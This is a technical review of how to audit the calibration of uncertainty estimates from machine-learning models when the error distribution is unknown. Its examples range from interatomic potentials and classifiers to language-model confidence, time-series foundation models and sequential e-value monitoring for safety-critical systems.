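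Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, modelled the forces between silicon atoms and estimated the relative uncertainty of each force from how much the model changed when the fit omitted one training configuration, then scaled all the uncertainties with a single conformal quantile. On held-out data, the 90% regions contained 87% of the forces for a small model and 90% for a larger one. The small model's regions covered too few of the forces around screw dislocations, a type of crystal defect that Kermode had left out of the fit.

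Kermode also propagated the uncertainties to 21 properties of silicon, using a scale fitted to held-out forces. The intervals covered most of the 20 properties that Kermode scored for coverage but failed for point defects, such as a missing or an extra atom. The larger model underestimated the energies needed to form these defects by 0.1 to 0.6 electronvolts. All the training examples of defects were snapshots of hot, vibrating atoms, whereas the test used atoms that had settled into their resting positions. Omitting one configuration at a time can't reveal a bias that all of them share. Kermode measured the bias from the training data and added it to the uncertainty. This brought coverage close to the target, but Kermode devised the correction after seeing the results.

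Even when cases are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. We calculate that with 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage of nominal 90% intervals has a standard deviation of three percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

Each coverage level also needs its own quantile. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* uses a version that produces a whole predictive distribution from past errors, with guaranteed average calibration. This distribution rises in steps, so it is awkward for methods that need a smooth curve. The paper therefore also proposes keeping the model's predictions but replacing the normal error distribution with one whose shape is fitted to cross-validated errors. This again assumes a family of distributions, though a more flexible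 one.

Guarantees for single predictions also don't automatically carry over to quantities calculated from several of them. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, note that an energy difference is often more accurate than either energy because the errors partly cancel. In their experiments with silicon crystals, computing a separate interval for each energy produced regions for the elastic constants that either had too little coverage or were unnecessarily large. They obtained better regions by using the correlations their model predicted between the energies.

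Conformal prediction replaces the intervals implied by the stated uncertainties but doesn't show that those uncertainties are calibrated. If a model doubles every u, all the scores halve, q halves and the intervals stay the same. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* treats qu as the calibrated uncertainty, but qu is the half-width of an interval at one level, not a standard deviation. For normal errors, q is about 1.645 at the 90% level even when u is perfectly calibrated.

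### Faults that average coverage hides

The simplest conformal score is the absolute error, which the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) uses to explain the method. This score gives every prediction an interval of the same width. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) warns that such intervals can be too wide where the model is accurate and too narrow where it isn't.

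Dividing errors by u helps only if u distinguishes the easy cases from the hard ones. In the earlier batch, u is 2 for both hydrocarbons and fluorine compounds, so it does not distinguish them. If errors are normal within each group and there are many calibration cases, we calculate that 90% conformal intervals would contain 90% of the outcomes overall, but 99.9% for hydrocarbons and only 80% for fluorine compounds.

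No method can guarantee the right coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data, as Braun and colleagues explain, so auditors have to look for inputs where the coverage is wrong. The common approach is to divide the cases into groups and compare coverage between them, but this can fail when there are many input variables. Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the size of the errors, and built 90% intervals of constant width. The coverage for a given input differed from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. With 1,500 test cases, grouping by similarity of inputs gave an average gap of 1.6 points for these intervals and 1.4 points for ideal intervals with the right coverage everywhere, so it barely distinguished the two.

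They instead train a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether each outcome will fall inside its interval. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can achieve a better expected proper score than a constant forecast of 90%. A classifier that beats this forecast on cases it did not train on is therefore evidence that coverage differs from 90% for some inputs, and the improvement in score gives a conservative estimate of the deviation. In the simulation, the estimated average deviation was 9.1 points for the constant-width intervals and about zero for the ideal ones.

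The test makes no assumption about D, and an auditor can apply it to any stated interval, including the prediction plus or minus 1.96u. Its power depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, estimates based on grouping averaged 34% of the largest deviation any method found, while a fast method based on decision trees averaged 69%. A result near zero can therefore mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier was too weak to detect uneven coverage.

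## Do classifiers and language models have the same problem?

Braun and colleagues' test needs no D because it examines an event with only two outcomes, in which the interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Many AI systems give probabilities for such events directly. An image classifier might give a 70% probability that a picture shows a pedestrian, and a language model might answer a question and state 80% confidence in its answer. If the 80% is calibrated, the answer is right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2, so, as in Spiegelhalter's test, there is no distribution shape to assume.

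In *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions*, Wüthrich (2024) tests whether the average insurance claim at each price level equals the price. How far the average can stray by chance depends on the variance of the claims at that level. The insurer has to estimate this variance from past data because it can't be calculated from the price. When outcomes are not limited to yes or no, Gneiting and Resin call the choice of how to generate artificial outcomes the "critical question". For a yes-or-no outcome, the obvious method is to draw a yes with the stated probability.

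### Simulating a calibrated classifier

Statisticians call the simulation for this case consistency resampling. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced it for weather forecasts. A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against their forecast probabilities, and the simulation adds bars that show how far the two could differ by chance if the forecasts were right. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, used the same idea to test classifiers:

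1. From the classifier's N predictions, draw N at random, with replacement.
2. For each of these, draw an artificial outcome from the stated probabilities. An answer with 80% confidence counts as right with probability 0.8.
3. Compute the calibration error from the drawn predictions and the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat this many times.
5. Find the share of simulated errors that are at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value, and a small one is evidence of miscalibration.

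Step 2 replaces drawing an error from an assumed D. But the test can still reject a calibrated model more often than intended. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, showed this with 10,000 artificial datasets, each with 250 predictions over ten classes. They drew the labels from the predictions themselves, so the model was perfectly calibrated. They also proposed tests based on a calibration measure that doesn't require sorting predictions into bins, and the best of these came close to the intended rejection rate.

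We suspect that step 1 causes the excess rejections. Drawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the predictions and repeats others, so the artificial data occupy fewer bins and tend to have smaller errors than real data from a calibrated model. An auditor can avoid this by skipping step 1 and keeping the actual predictions, as the simulation for regression models keeps the actual uncertainties. If the cases are independent, the artificial outcomes then have exactly the same distribution as real outcomes from a calibrated model, however small the test set.

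### The expected calibration error

The most common statistic for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Like the ENCE, it averages absolute gaps, so chance alone keeps it above zero.

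Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions with confidence near 0.8, and an auditor sorts them into ten bins of 100. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct answers in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy is √(2/π) times this, so the expected ECE is about 0.03. We calculate that the measured ECE would lie between 0.018 and 0.048 in 95% of such tests. The expected ECE would be 0.01 with one bin and 0.10 with 100 bins.

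The reference value can make up most of the score in a small test set. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with 30 predictions in five bins and an ECE of 0.187. We calculate that a calibrated classifier with the same predictions would have an average ECE of 0.12. The observed score is about 1.7 standard deviations above that, which is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

The reference value also depends on how confident the model is. With ten bins of 100, we calculate the following values for a calibrated model:

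| Confidence | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 0.80 | 0.032 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 |

An ECE of 0.035 would therefore be unremarkable for a model with confidence near 0.8, while 0.025 would be far too high for one with confidence near 0.99. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally common classes that the inputs identify perfectly. One classifier always assigns 100% to the correct class, and the other always assigns 50% to each class. Both are calibrated, but on a single test case the first has an ECE of 0 and the second 0.5. They conclude that comparing two models' raw scores is unjustified, and recommend comparing p-values from the simulation instead.

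In large test sets, the ECE can instead underestimate miscalibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, it can't exceed the true miscalibration and is often lower, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Simulating the reference value doesn't correct this.

### What confidence calibration leaves out

For a problem with several classes, auditors usually check only the class with the highest probability. A model has confidence calibration if, among all cases where its top class gets a given probability, that class is correct with the same frequency. Resin and colleagues show how little this guarantees with an example of three classes:

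| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Actual probability | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The model picks class A with a stated confidence of 40% and is right 40% of the time, so it passes the check. But class B is actually the most likely, and class C is only a third as likely as stated. If class C were a dangerous tumor, the model would cause many false alarms.

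Even with two classes, a model can pass a check of confidence calibration and still be miscalibrated on each class. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, always with 80% confidence. If 90% of the "yes" answers and 70% of the "no" answers are right, its overall accuracy is 80% and it passes, though it is underconfident when it answers "yes" and overconfident when it answers "no".

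A full check would compare all the probabilities with the outcomes, but this is difficult with many classes. Widmann and colleagues found that the upward bias of the ECE grew with the number of classes, so even calibrated models got high scores. As a compromise, Resin and colleagues suggest combining confidence calibration with two simpler checks. The first tests marginal calibration. The second uses a table of predicted and actual classes to test whether the class the model picks is the most common one in those cases. Either of these two checks would catch the fault in the three-class example.

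### What the simulation still assumes

Consistency resampling treats the questions as independent. Suppose a reading test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and a language model always gives a confidence near 80%. It answers 91% of the questions correctly on 80 passages and 36% on the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its confidence is calibrated. But answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.3.

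The effect depends on how each passage's questions are spread across the bins. If each of ten bins holds all the questions from ten passages, we calculate an expected ECE of 0.061 instead of 0.032. A test based on a simulation that draws every answer independently would then reject this calibrated model nearly nine times out of ten at the 5% level. If each bin instead holds one question from every passage, the expected ECE stays at 0.032, but the measured ECE varies about 30% more from test to test than the simulation implies. As with neighboring weather stations, the stated probabilities don't show how strongly the outcomes depend on each other, so the auditor may have to assume a correlation, even without having to assume the shape of the errors.

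The simulation also assumes that the answer key is correct. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong, so that the auditor marks 3% of right answers as wrong but still marks every wrong answer as wrong. A calibrated model with 80% confidence then appears right 77.6% of the time, and its expected ECE rises from 0.032 to 0.039. For a model with 99% confidence, expected ECE rises from 0.007 to 0.030, about four times the simulated reference value. Unlike chance variation, this error does not shrink as the test grows, so a large enough test with a slightly faulty key will reject every calibrated model.

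Finally, a reference value applies to only one way of obtaining the confidence. Language models can give different numbers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Suppose a model states either 70% or 90% confidence at random each time, and 80% of its answers are right in either case. An auditor who asks each question once finds a gap of ten percentage points at both levels and an ECE of about 0.10. An auditor who asks each question many times and averages the confidence gets about 80% for every question and an ECE near 0.03. The simulated reference value is about 0.03 for both, so the model fails the first audit and passes the second. Both results are correct, because the first audit tests a system that uses a single response and the second tests one that uses an average.

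### Numerical estimates from language models

When a language model states the lower and upper limits of its intervals for numerical answers, an auditor doesn't need to assume an error distribution to check how often the intervals contain the true values.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small, low-cost models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. They asked the models for intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. If the questions are independent, the coverage of calibrated 99% intervals would have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. Errors in the answer key are also an unlikely explanation,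 since about a third of its answers would have to be wrong.

Asking for a higher level barely changed the coverage. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, including those from a second method that uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers as it generates text.

| Requested level | Coverage of intervals the model wrote | Coverage of intervals from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
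| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The second method removes most of the shortfall without changing the model. An auditor who tested only the written intervals would have greatly underestimated how much information the model had about its own uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each response reflects only a random slice of the model's inferred distribution, which would explain why coverage levels off however high the requested level. They also widened the intervals with conformal prediction, using 500 separate questions, which brought coverage close to the requested levels. The models were small and are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

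*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) offers a third way to obtain the uncertainty. It estimates several quantiles of a language model's numerical predictions from the model's internal activity, without generating any text. The method does not assume a normal or other standard shape, because the distribution may have several peaks. The quantiles describe what the model would predict, so an auditor still has to compare them with real outcomes.

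Other studies ask models for a whole distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had six frontier models express estimates of real-world quantities as Bayesian priors, which are probability distributions that represent beliefs before seeing the data. The priors were about as informative as five samples from the actual data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. An auditor can check such a prior without guessing its shape. But if the question specifies a family of distributions, that restriction may cause a poor fit in the tails.

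A predicted percentage does not always determine the distribution of outcomes. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models predicted the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tests, given the results of other agents. The paper reports expected calibration errors (ECE) between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points and describes the estimates as well calibrated. But a success rate is a number between 0 and 100%, not a yes-or-no event. A prediction of 40% doesn't specify how likely the actual rate is to be 35% or 55%, so consistency resampling can't supply a reference value unless the auditor assumes a distribution for the errors. Two of the tests had only 20 and 23 agents, and if each bin held a single agent, the ECE would be the average absolute error of the predictions. The models also gave a plausible range for each estimate. If the ranges had come with a stated coverage level, an auditor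 could check them by counting how many contain the actual rate, without assuming an error distribution.

### Time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of data, such as electricity use and sales, and can then forecast new series without further training. Some output the parameters of a distribution and others output quantiles or random future paths, but an auditor can obtain quantiles from all of them. A common check compares the share of outcomes at or below each of the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% with that quantile's stated level, then averages the absolute differences. This average is the probabilistic calibration error (PCE).

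The PCE doesn't assume a shape for the errors, but its reference value is above zero. For N independent outcomes, we calculate that a perfect forecaster would score about 0.34/√N, which is 0.05 for 45 outcomes and 0.01 for 1,000.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on six datasets. The PCE was generally close to or below 0.05, except on a difficult patent dataset, and the models were neither consistently overconfident nor consistently underconfident. Whether a PCE of 0.05 is larger than chance alone would produce depends on the number of independent outcomes used to calculate it. The heart-rate data, for example, supplied 1,800 forecasts, but these came from overlapping stretches of six series, so the number of independent outcomes is much smaller and hard to determine.

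They also attached different output layers to the same networks, some producing the parameters of a distribution and others producing quantiles. The choice generally made little difference to calibration. This suggests that the assumed family of distributions matters fairly little for a forecast's central quantiles, though the PCE doesn't measure calibration beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles.

Two larger comparisons used the same benchmark collection. *From Tables to Time* (2025) measured the PCE, under a different name, on 81 tasks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets and added two stricter measures. One computes the error separately for each step into the future, so that mistakes at different steps can't cancel out. The other also compares forecasts with low and high predicted values. The table shows four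 models that appear in both comparisons.

| Model | PCE, 81 tasks | PCE, 55 datasets | Separately for each step | Also by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Sundial-Base | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Sundial is clearly the worst in both comparisons. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes in the 2026 study. The differences between the other three are less certain, because Chronos-Bolt is last of the three in one comparison and nearly level with the first in the other.

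Stricter measures produce higher scores partly because they divide the data more finely, which adds chance variation. To find out how much of the last increase was real, the 2026 study took each series' complete record of which outcomes fell below which quantiles and reassigned it to another series at random, leaving the forecasts in place. This breaks any link between predicted value and coverage but preserves the dependence over time within each series. The method requires no simulated errors, though the series must be comparable and independent of each other. Chance accounted for about half of the increase for TiRex and about three quarters for another model, TimesFM.

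The remaining differences can be large. When the model Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The average did not show this because the errors at low predicted values went in the opposite direction. Recalibrating the quantiles with the same correction for every forecast reduced the PCE by 37% on average across models, but left errors of this kind essentially unchanged.

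Outcomes that often take exactly the same value create another problem for the reference value. At night, a perfect forecast of solar power gives zero with certainty, so all its quantiles are zero, every outcome is at or below them, and its coverage is 100% at every level. We calculate that its PCE is 0.5, the worst possible score. The 2026 study flags datasets with such values and checks that its conclusions don't depend on them. Randomizing the PIT value where the forecast's cumulative distribution jumps, as forecasters do for rainfall, would give this forecast a proper reference value.

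*$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a newer model of this kind, reports coverage for each quantile as well as for the bands between them. Both are useful because a band can contain the right share of outcomes even when both of its limits are too high. Overall coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at all eleven quantiles. The two bands examined were too narrow, with coverage 1.6 and 2.2 points below the stated level.

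An auditor can avoid assuming a distribution's shape only at the quantile levels that the model provides. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) could not include the original intervals of the foundation models it tested in its comparisons at 90% and 95%, because the models give only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, and the widest interval these provide is 80%. To get a wider interval, a user has to assume a shape for the tails. Suppose the 80% interval is exactly right and the user extends it with a normal curve, but the errors follow t_s(6). We calculate that the resulting 95% interval would contain 93.0% of the outcomes and the 99% interval 97.2%, so nearly three times as many outcomes as intended would fall outside the 99% interval.

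## How should an audit be run when the error distribution is unknown?

An auditor who has only a prediction and a stated uncertainty u for each case can't avoid every assumption about D, but can find out whether the verdict depends on it. In the 2024 study of simulated reference values, Pernot recommends a workflow for doing this. The procedure below builds on that workflow and adds "undetermined" as a possible verdict:

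1. Record what kind of uncertainty the model states and which errors it should cover.
2. Inspect the z-scores for bias and heavy tails.
3. Where possible, use a statistic whose reference value is the same for every D.
4. Otherwise, simulate the reference value under at least two error distributions.
5. Compare each reference value with a bootstrap interval around the observed statistic.
6. Report "undetermined" if the verdict changes with the assumed distribution.

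The auditor should choose the statistics, bins and alternative distributions before seeing any results. Wibbeke and colleagues found that metrics often disagree about the same recalibrated model, and warned that this lets people pick the metrics that make a method look successful.

### Why each step is needed

The auditor needs to assume a D only if the model states a bare standard deviation and its method implies no particular shape.

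The auditor also needs to know which errors u describes. Frömbgen and colleagues distinguish errors from simplifying the chemical system, from approximations in the theory and from numerical calculation. They note that leaving out one of these sources generally amounts to changing the benchmark. For example, a network trained to imitate quantum-chemical calculations may give correct uncertainties for its deviation from those calculations but still fail an audit against experiments, because the errors of the calculations add to its own.

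A biased model can pass the check on the mean squared z-score (ZMS) even when its uncertainties don't match the spread of its errors. The logP network trained on 150,000 molecules has z-scores with a variance of about 0.90, so its uncertainties are somewhat too large for that spread. But the ZMS is the variance plus the square of the mean, and the mean of −0.26 adds 0.07. This offsets most of the difference and brings the ZMS to 0.97, close enough to the target of 1 for the model to pass. Heavy tails matter at this stage because they make bootstrap intervals for the ZMS unreliable.

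The reference values for the ZMS, the coverage at 1.96u and confidence curves based on the root mean squared error hardly change between most plausible choices of the error distribution D, so the auditor needs to compare distributions mainly for the ENCE and similar statistics.

Testing a model under two error distributions, such as Pernot's normal D and t_s(6), can also give the verdict for the distributions between them. The ENCE's reference value rises steadily as the tails of a Student distribution get heavier, so a model whose ENCE is too high under both also fails for every ν above 6. It might still pass under t_s(3), which has heavier tails.

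Pernot's own rule for the last step is stricter: if the simulated reference values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, Pernot considers the statistic too sensitive to D and advises against using it for validation at all. But with 10,000 simulations, the uncertainty of an ENCE reference value is only about 0.0001, so almost any difference would disqualify the statistic, and running more simulations would make the rule stricter still. The rule would also discard clear results, such as the one for the perovskite Gaussian process, whose ENCE of 0.244 is more than three times its reference value under either distribution. Comparing verdicts instead of reference values keeps that result and still flags cases where the choice of D matters.

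### An invented audit

Suppose a model predicts the energies of 2,000 molecules and its z-scores show no bias. The ZMS is close to 1. The errors are smaller than u for 73% of the molecules and smaller than 1.96u for 95%. The ENCE is 0.080 with 20 bins.

The ZMS and the coverage at 1.96u both match their reference values. With 2,000 predictions and a kurtosis of about 6, the ZMS varies by about ±0.10 by chance, so the overall size of the uncertainties is right to within about 5%.

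The ENCE has a reference value of 0.056 for normal errors and 0.082 for t_s(6). If its bootstrap interval runs from 0.060 to 0.090, the model fails under normal errors (ζ = 1.2) but passes under t_s(6) (ζ = −0.2), so the ENCE verdict is undetermined. Simulated intervals would lead to the same disagreement. In Pernot's simulations for a dataset of almost the same size, 95% of calibrated models fell between 0.038 and 0.076 under normal errors and between 0.055 and 0.114 under t_s(6).

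The other statistics contain some evidence about D. We calculated what four different models would score on average:

| | Observed | Correct u, normal errors | u 10% too large, normal errors | Correct u, t_s(6) errors | u wrong for every molecule, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within 1 u | 73% | 68.3% | 72.9% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Errors within 1.96 u | 95% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
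| ZMS | about 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| ENCE | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.08 |

If the uncertainties were correct and the errors normal, about 68.3% of the errors would be smaller than u. The observed 73% is about 4.5 standard deviations higher, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. Uncertainties that are 10% too large would explain the 73%, but then the ZMS would be far below 1 and the coverage at 1.96u would be about 97%. Heavy-tailed z-scores explain all four observations.

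However, they don't show that the uncertainties are right. In the last column, u is 29% too large for 80% of the molecules, say the hydrocarbons. For the other 20%, the fluorine compounds, typical errors are 61% larger than u. The errors are normal within each group, and both groups are spread randomly across the bins. This model matches the observations about as well as the one with correct uncertainties, but its ±1.96u intervals contain 99% of the outcomes for hydrocarbons and only 78% for fluorine compounds.

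Grouping the molecules by composition would help tell the two models apart. With 400 fluorine compounds, a coverage of 78% instead of 95% would be unmistakable, but the auditor has to think of that grouping. Looking at the most extreme errors doesn't help, because both models would produce about five errors beyond 4u among 2,000 predictions.

Even if D really is t_s(6), we also cannot fully establish whether the model is calibrated at each level of u. If the typical error in each bin were 5% larger or smaller than stated, we estimate that the ENCE would rise by only about 0.01, less than its chance variation between test sets. These differences would have to reach roughly 10% before the ENCE tended to exceed the range for calibrated models.

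An honest report would say that the uncertainties are about the right size overall and that the z-scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution. It would also say that calibration is undetermined at each level of u and untested for each type of molecule.

### Does fitting D to the z-scores hide the fault?

The auditor could try to settle the ENCE verdict by estimating D from the z-scores. If 73% of 2,000 errors are smaller than u, the best-fitting Student distribution has a ν between about 5 and 10. But the z-scores follow D only if the model is calibrated, so fitting D to them may hide the miscalibration that the audit is meant to detect.

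How much this matters depends on where the fault is. Suppose the errors are normal, but 20% smaller than stated in half of the bins and 17% larger in the other half. The pooled z-scores then have a kurtosis of 3.4, and a D fitted to match it raises the ENCE's reference value only from 0.056 to about 0.062. The observed ENCE would be at least 0.18, so the model would still clearly fail. The same reasoning rules out differences between bins as the cause of the heavy tails in the invented audit, because with the same scale errors as in the last column of the table, they would give an ENCE of about 0.30 instead of 0.080.

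Faults within bins are harder to find because the ENCE misses those that cancel out. For the model in the last column of the table, a D fitted to the pooled z-scores would give about the right reference value, but it would be a mistake to treat the heavy tails as a harmless property of D and stop looking for faults.

Comparing the tails of the z-scores before and after grouping is more useful than fitting D on half of the data and testing the other half, which doesn't solve the problem because both halves contain the same fault. In this example, the pooled z-scores have a kurtosis of 4.9, but the kurtosis within each group is 3, as for normal errors. If the tails become lighter when the auditor groups molecules by composition, wrong uncertainties probably caused at least part of the heaviness. If the tails stay heavy in every grouping the auditor tries, a heavy-tailed D becomes more plausible,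 though the auditor may have missed the grouping that matters.

### Pass-or-fail tests for safety-critical systems

Valentin argued in April 2026 that a calibration check for vehicles, medical monitors and other safety-critical systems should end in a pass or a fail, with a controlled rate of false alarms. An engineer can't base a specification on a score that merely "looks good". Valentin's framework separates four choices, so engineers can change one without reworking the others: the form of the forecast, the measure of disagreement with the outcomes, the definition of acceptable calibration, and the test that produces the decision.

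Valentin's one-sided test rejects only overconfidence, because intervals that are too narrow expose a robot or a patient to hidden risk, whereas intervals that are too wide only make the system more cautious than necessary. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on folded PIT values, the one-sided threshold is

c = √(ln(1/α) / 2N)

which is 0.064 for 365 forecasts at the 5% level.

Adding a tolerance to this threshold matters mainly for very large test sets. If the errors are normal and the stated uncertainties are 3% too small, we calculate that the test without a tolerance tends to reject the model once the test set reaches about 7,000 forecasts. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would nearly always accept the model, whatever the size of the test set.

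Valentin tested this on forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at one weather station for the 365 days after a starting period in 2016. Each forecast was a normal distribution, with a mean and standard deviation estimated from the preceding 30 days. The verdict depended on the test:

| Test | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on PIT values | fail | fail |
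| Coverage at 18 levels, corrected for multiple tests | fail | pass |
| One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on folded PIT values | pass | pass |

We calculate that a constant bias in the forecast mean was too small to explain the failure in the top row. The average forecast was within a tenth of a degree of the average temperature, and the average stated uncertainty was 3.2 degrees. A constant bias of a tenth of a degree would produce a gap of only about 0.01, whereas the reported p-value of 0.001 requires a gap of about 0.10. Valentin attributes the failure to a small bias, which a safety engineer could accept as long as the intervals are wide enough. Skewed errors, which a normal forecast can't represent, could have contributed, as could biases in opposite directions on days with small and large stated uncertainties.

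The pass in the bottom row is also weaker than it seems. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows the same shortfall at every level, although coverage varies much less by chance at 99% than at 50%. With 365 forecasts, about four outcomes should fall outside the 99% intervals, but the test would not reject at that level even if 27 did. A separate one-sided binomial test of the 99% intervals would reject the forecasts if eight outcomes fell outside. In Valentin's data, separate coverage tests found failures at several high levels that the single test missed. An engineer who cares most about rare large errors should therefore test the relevant level directly.

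### Checking a system while it runs

An ordinary test fixes the number of cases in advance. If an engineer repeats it every day and stops at the first rejection, the chance of a false alarm grows. Valentin uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against calibration whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether 90% intervals really contain only 80% of the outcomes. The running e-value starts at 1. Each time an outcome falls inside its interval, the engineer multiplies the e-value by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. Each time an outcome falls outside, the engineer multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. For a calibrated model, the average factor is

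0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1

so the e-value has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the check runs. The engineer can look at it after every forecast and raise an alarm when it passes 20.

How quickly the audit detects poor coverage depends on the alternative that the engineer chooses. With an alternative of 80%, we calculate that the e-value tends to reach 20 after about 70 forecasts if the true coverage is 80%, but after nearly 800 if it is 85%. If the true coverage is 85% and the engineer chooses 85% as the alternative, it takes about 250 forecasts.

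On the weather data, the e-value for the 90% intervals rose above 20 between the 100th and 150th forecasts, after a run of outcomes outside their intervals, and later fell. A running check would therefore have raised an alarm during the year, even though the year as a whole passed the one-sided test.

Valentin's other experiment simulated a robot that estimated its position from noisy distances to beacons. The robot drifted slightly, but its software did not account for this. The software represented the distribution over positions with 500 weighted points, called particles. At each step, the check picked a random direction, formed a 90% interval from the particles along that direction, and updated the e-value according to whether the interval contained the true position.

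| Drift | Runs with an alarm within 500 steps | Median step of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Alarms became more frequent and came earlier as the drift grew, but even at twice the baseline, more than half of the runs produced no alarm. If directions are chosen at random, the engineer doesn't need to know where the error lies, but the evidence is weaker when the error is mostly in one direction.

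This check handles dependence between steps better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but it requires a strong form of calibration, in which each interval has a 90% chance of containing the next outcome given everything that happened before. An alarm can therefore mean that errors come in predictable runs, even if long-run coverage is correct.

### When the model supplies only a mean and a standard deviation

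The particle cloud is a full predictive distribution, so the robot check needs no assumed shape. For a model that gives only a mean and a standard deviation, Valentin's basic tests use a normal distribution to compute the intervals and PIT values, so they test the standard deviations and the normal shape together, as do the other PIT checks that assume normal errors.

The consequences depend on which interval level the engineer monitors. For a model with correct standard deviations and t_s(6) errors, we calculate that 90% intervals that assume normal errors contain 90.9% of the outcomes, so an e-value for low coverage would rarely raise an alarm. The corresponding 99% intervals contain only 98.0%, and an e-value with 98% as the alternative would tend to reach 20 after roughly 800 forecasts.

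That alarm is false if the developer claimed only that the standard deviations were right, because it comes from the auditor's assumption about the error distribution. But if the robot's planner uses the normal 99% intervals to stay away from a cliff, the alarm is justified, because those intervals are too narrow.

When a one-sided test fails, Valentin recommends increasing all the stated uncertainties until the test passes. In this example, the uncertainties would have to increase by about 18% for the 99% intervals to have the right coverage. The 90% intervals would then contain about 94% of the outcomes. The system would be safer, but its standard deviations would no longer be correct.

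Valentin also replaced the robot's particle cloud with a normal distribution that had the same mean and covariance. Coverage at the 50% level fell from 49% to 46%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the normal version with a p-value of 0.046. That p-value is doubtful because the test treats consecutive positions as independent. Still, the experiment illustrates how discarding the shape of a forecast can make the same system look worse.

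The framework also accepts Student distributions, so an auditor can run each test once with a normal distribution and once with t_s(6). If only one version passes, the result is undetermined, as with the ENCE.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Bank regulators specify a reference value for one kind of forecast. If a bank forecasts a loss that it expects to exceed on 1% of days, its actual losses should exceed that amount on about 2.5 days in 250. We searched medical device guidance, international and German standards, an AI assessment catalog and material from the UK's National Physical Laboratory for an equivalent value for the stated uncertainties of AI systems. We found requests to document or measure calibration, but no numerical reference value and no instruction about which error distribution to assume.

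In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance for medical devices that use AI. The agency asks manufacturers to explain any calibration of a model's output and describes information about output uncertainty as important for reviewers. It suggests that repeatability or reproducibility studies, which show whether a device gives similar results under repeated or changed conditions, can help quantify this uncertainty. A device could give the same wrong answer every time, so these studies can't replace a comparison of stated uncertainties with actual errors.

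The older *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) comes closer to requiring a test. It requires developers to specify at least one metric for the quality of uncertainty estimates, with target intervals, and gives the ECE as an example. It also warns that a system for detecting people could meet its overall target while being overconfident about people in bright clothes.

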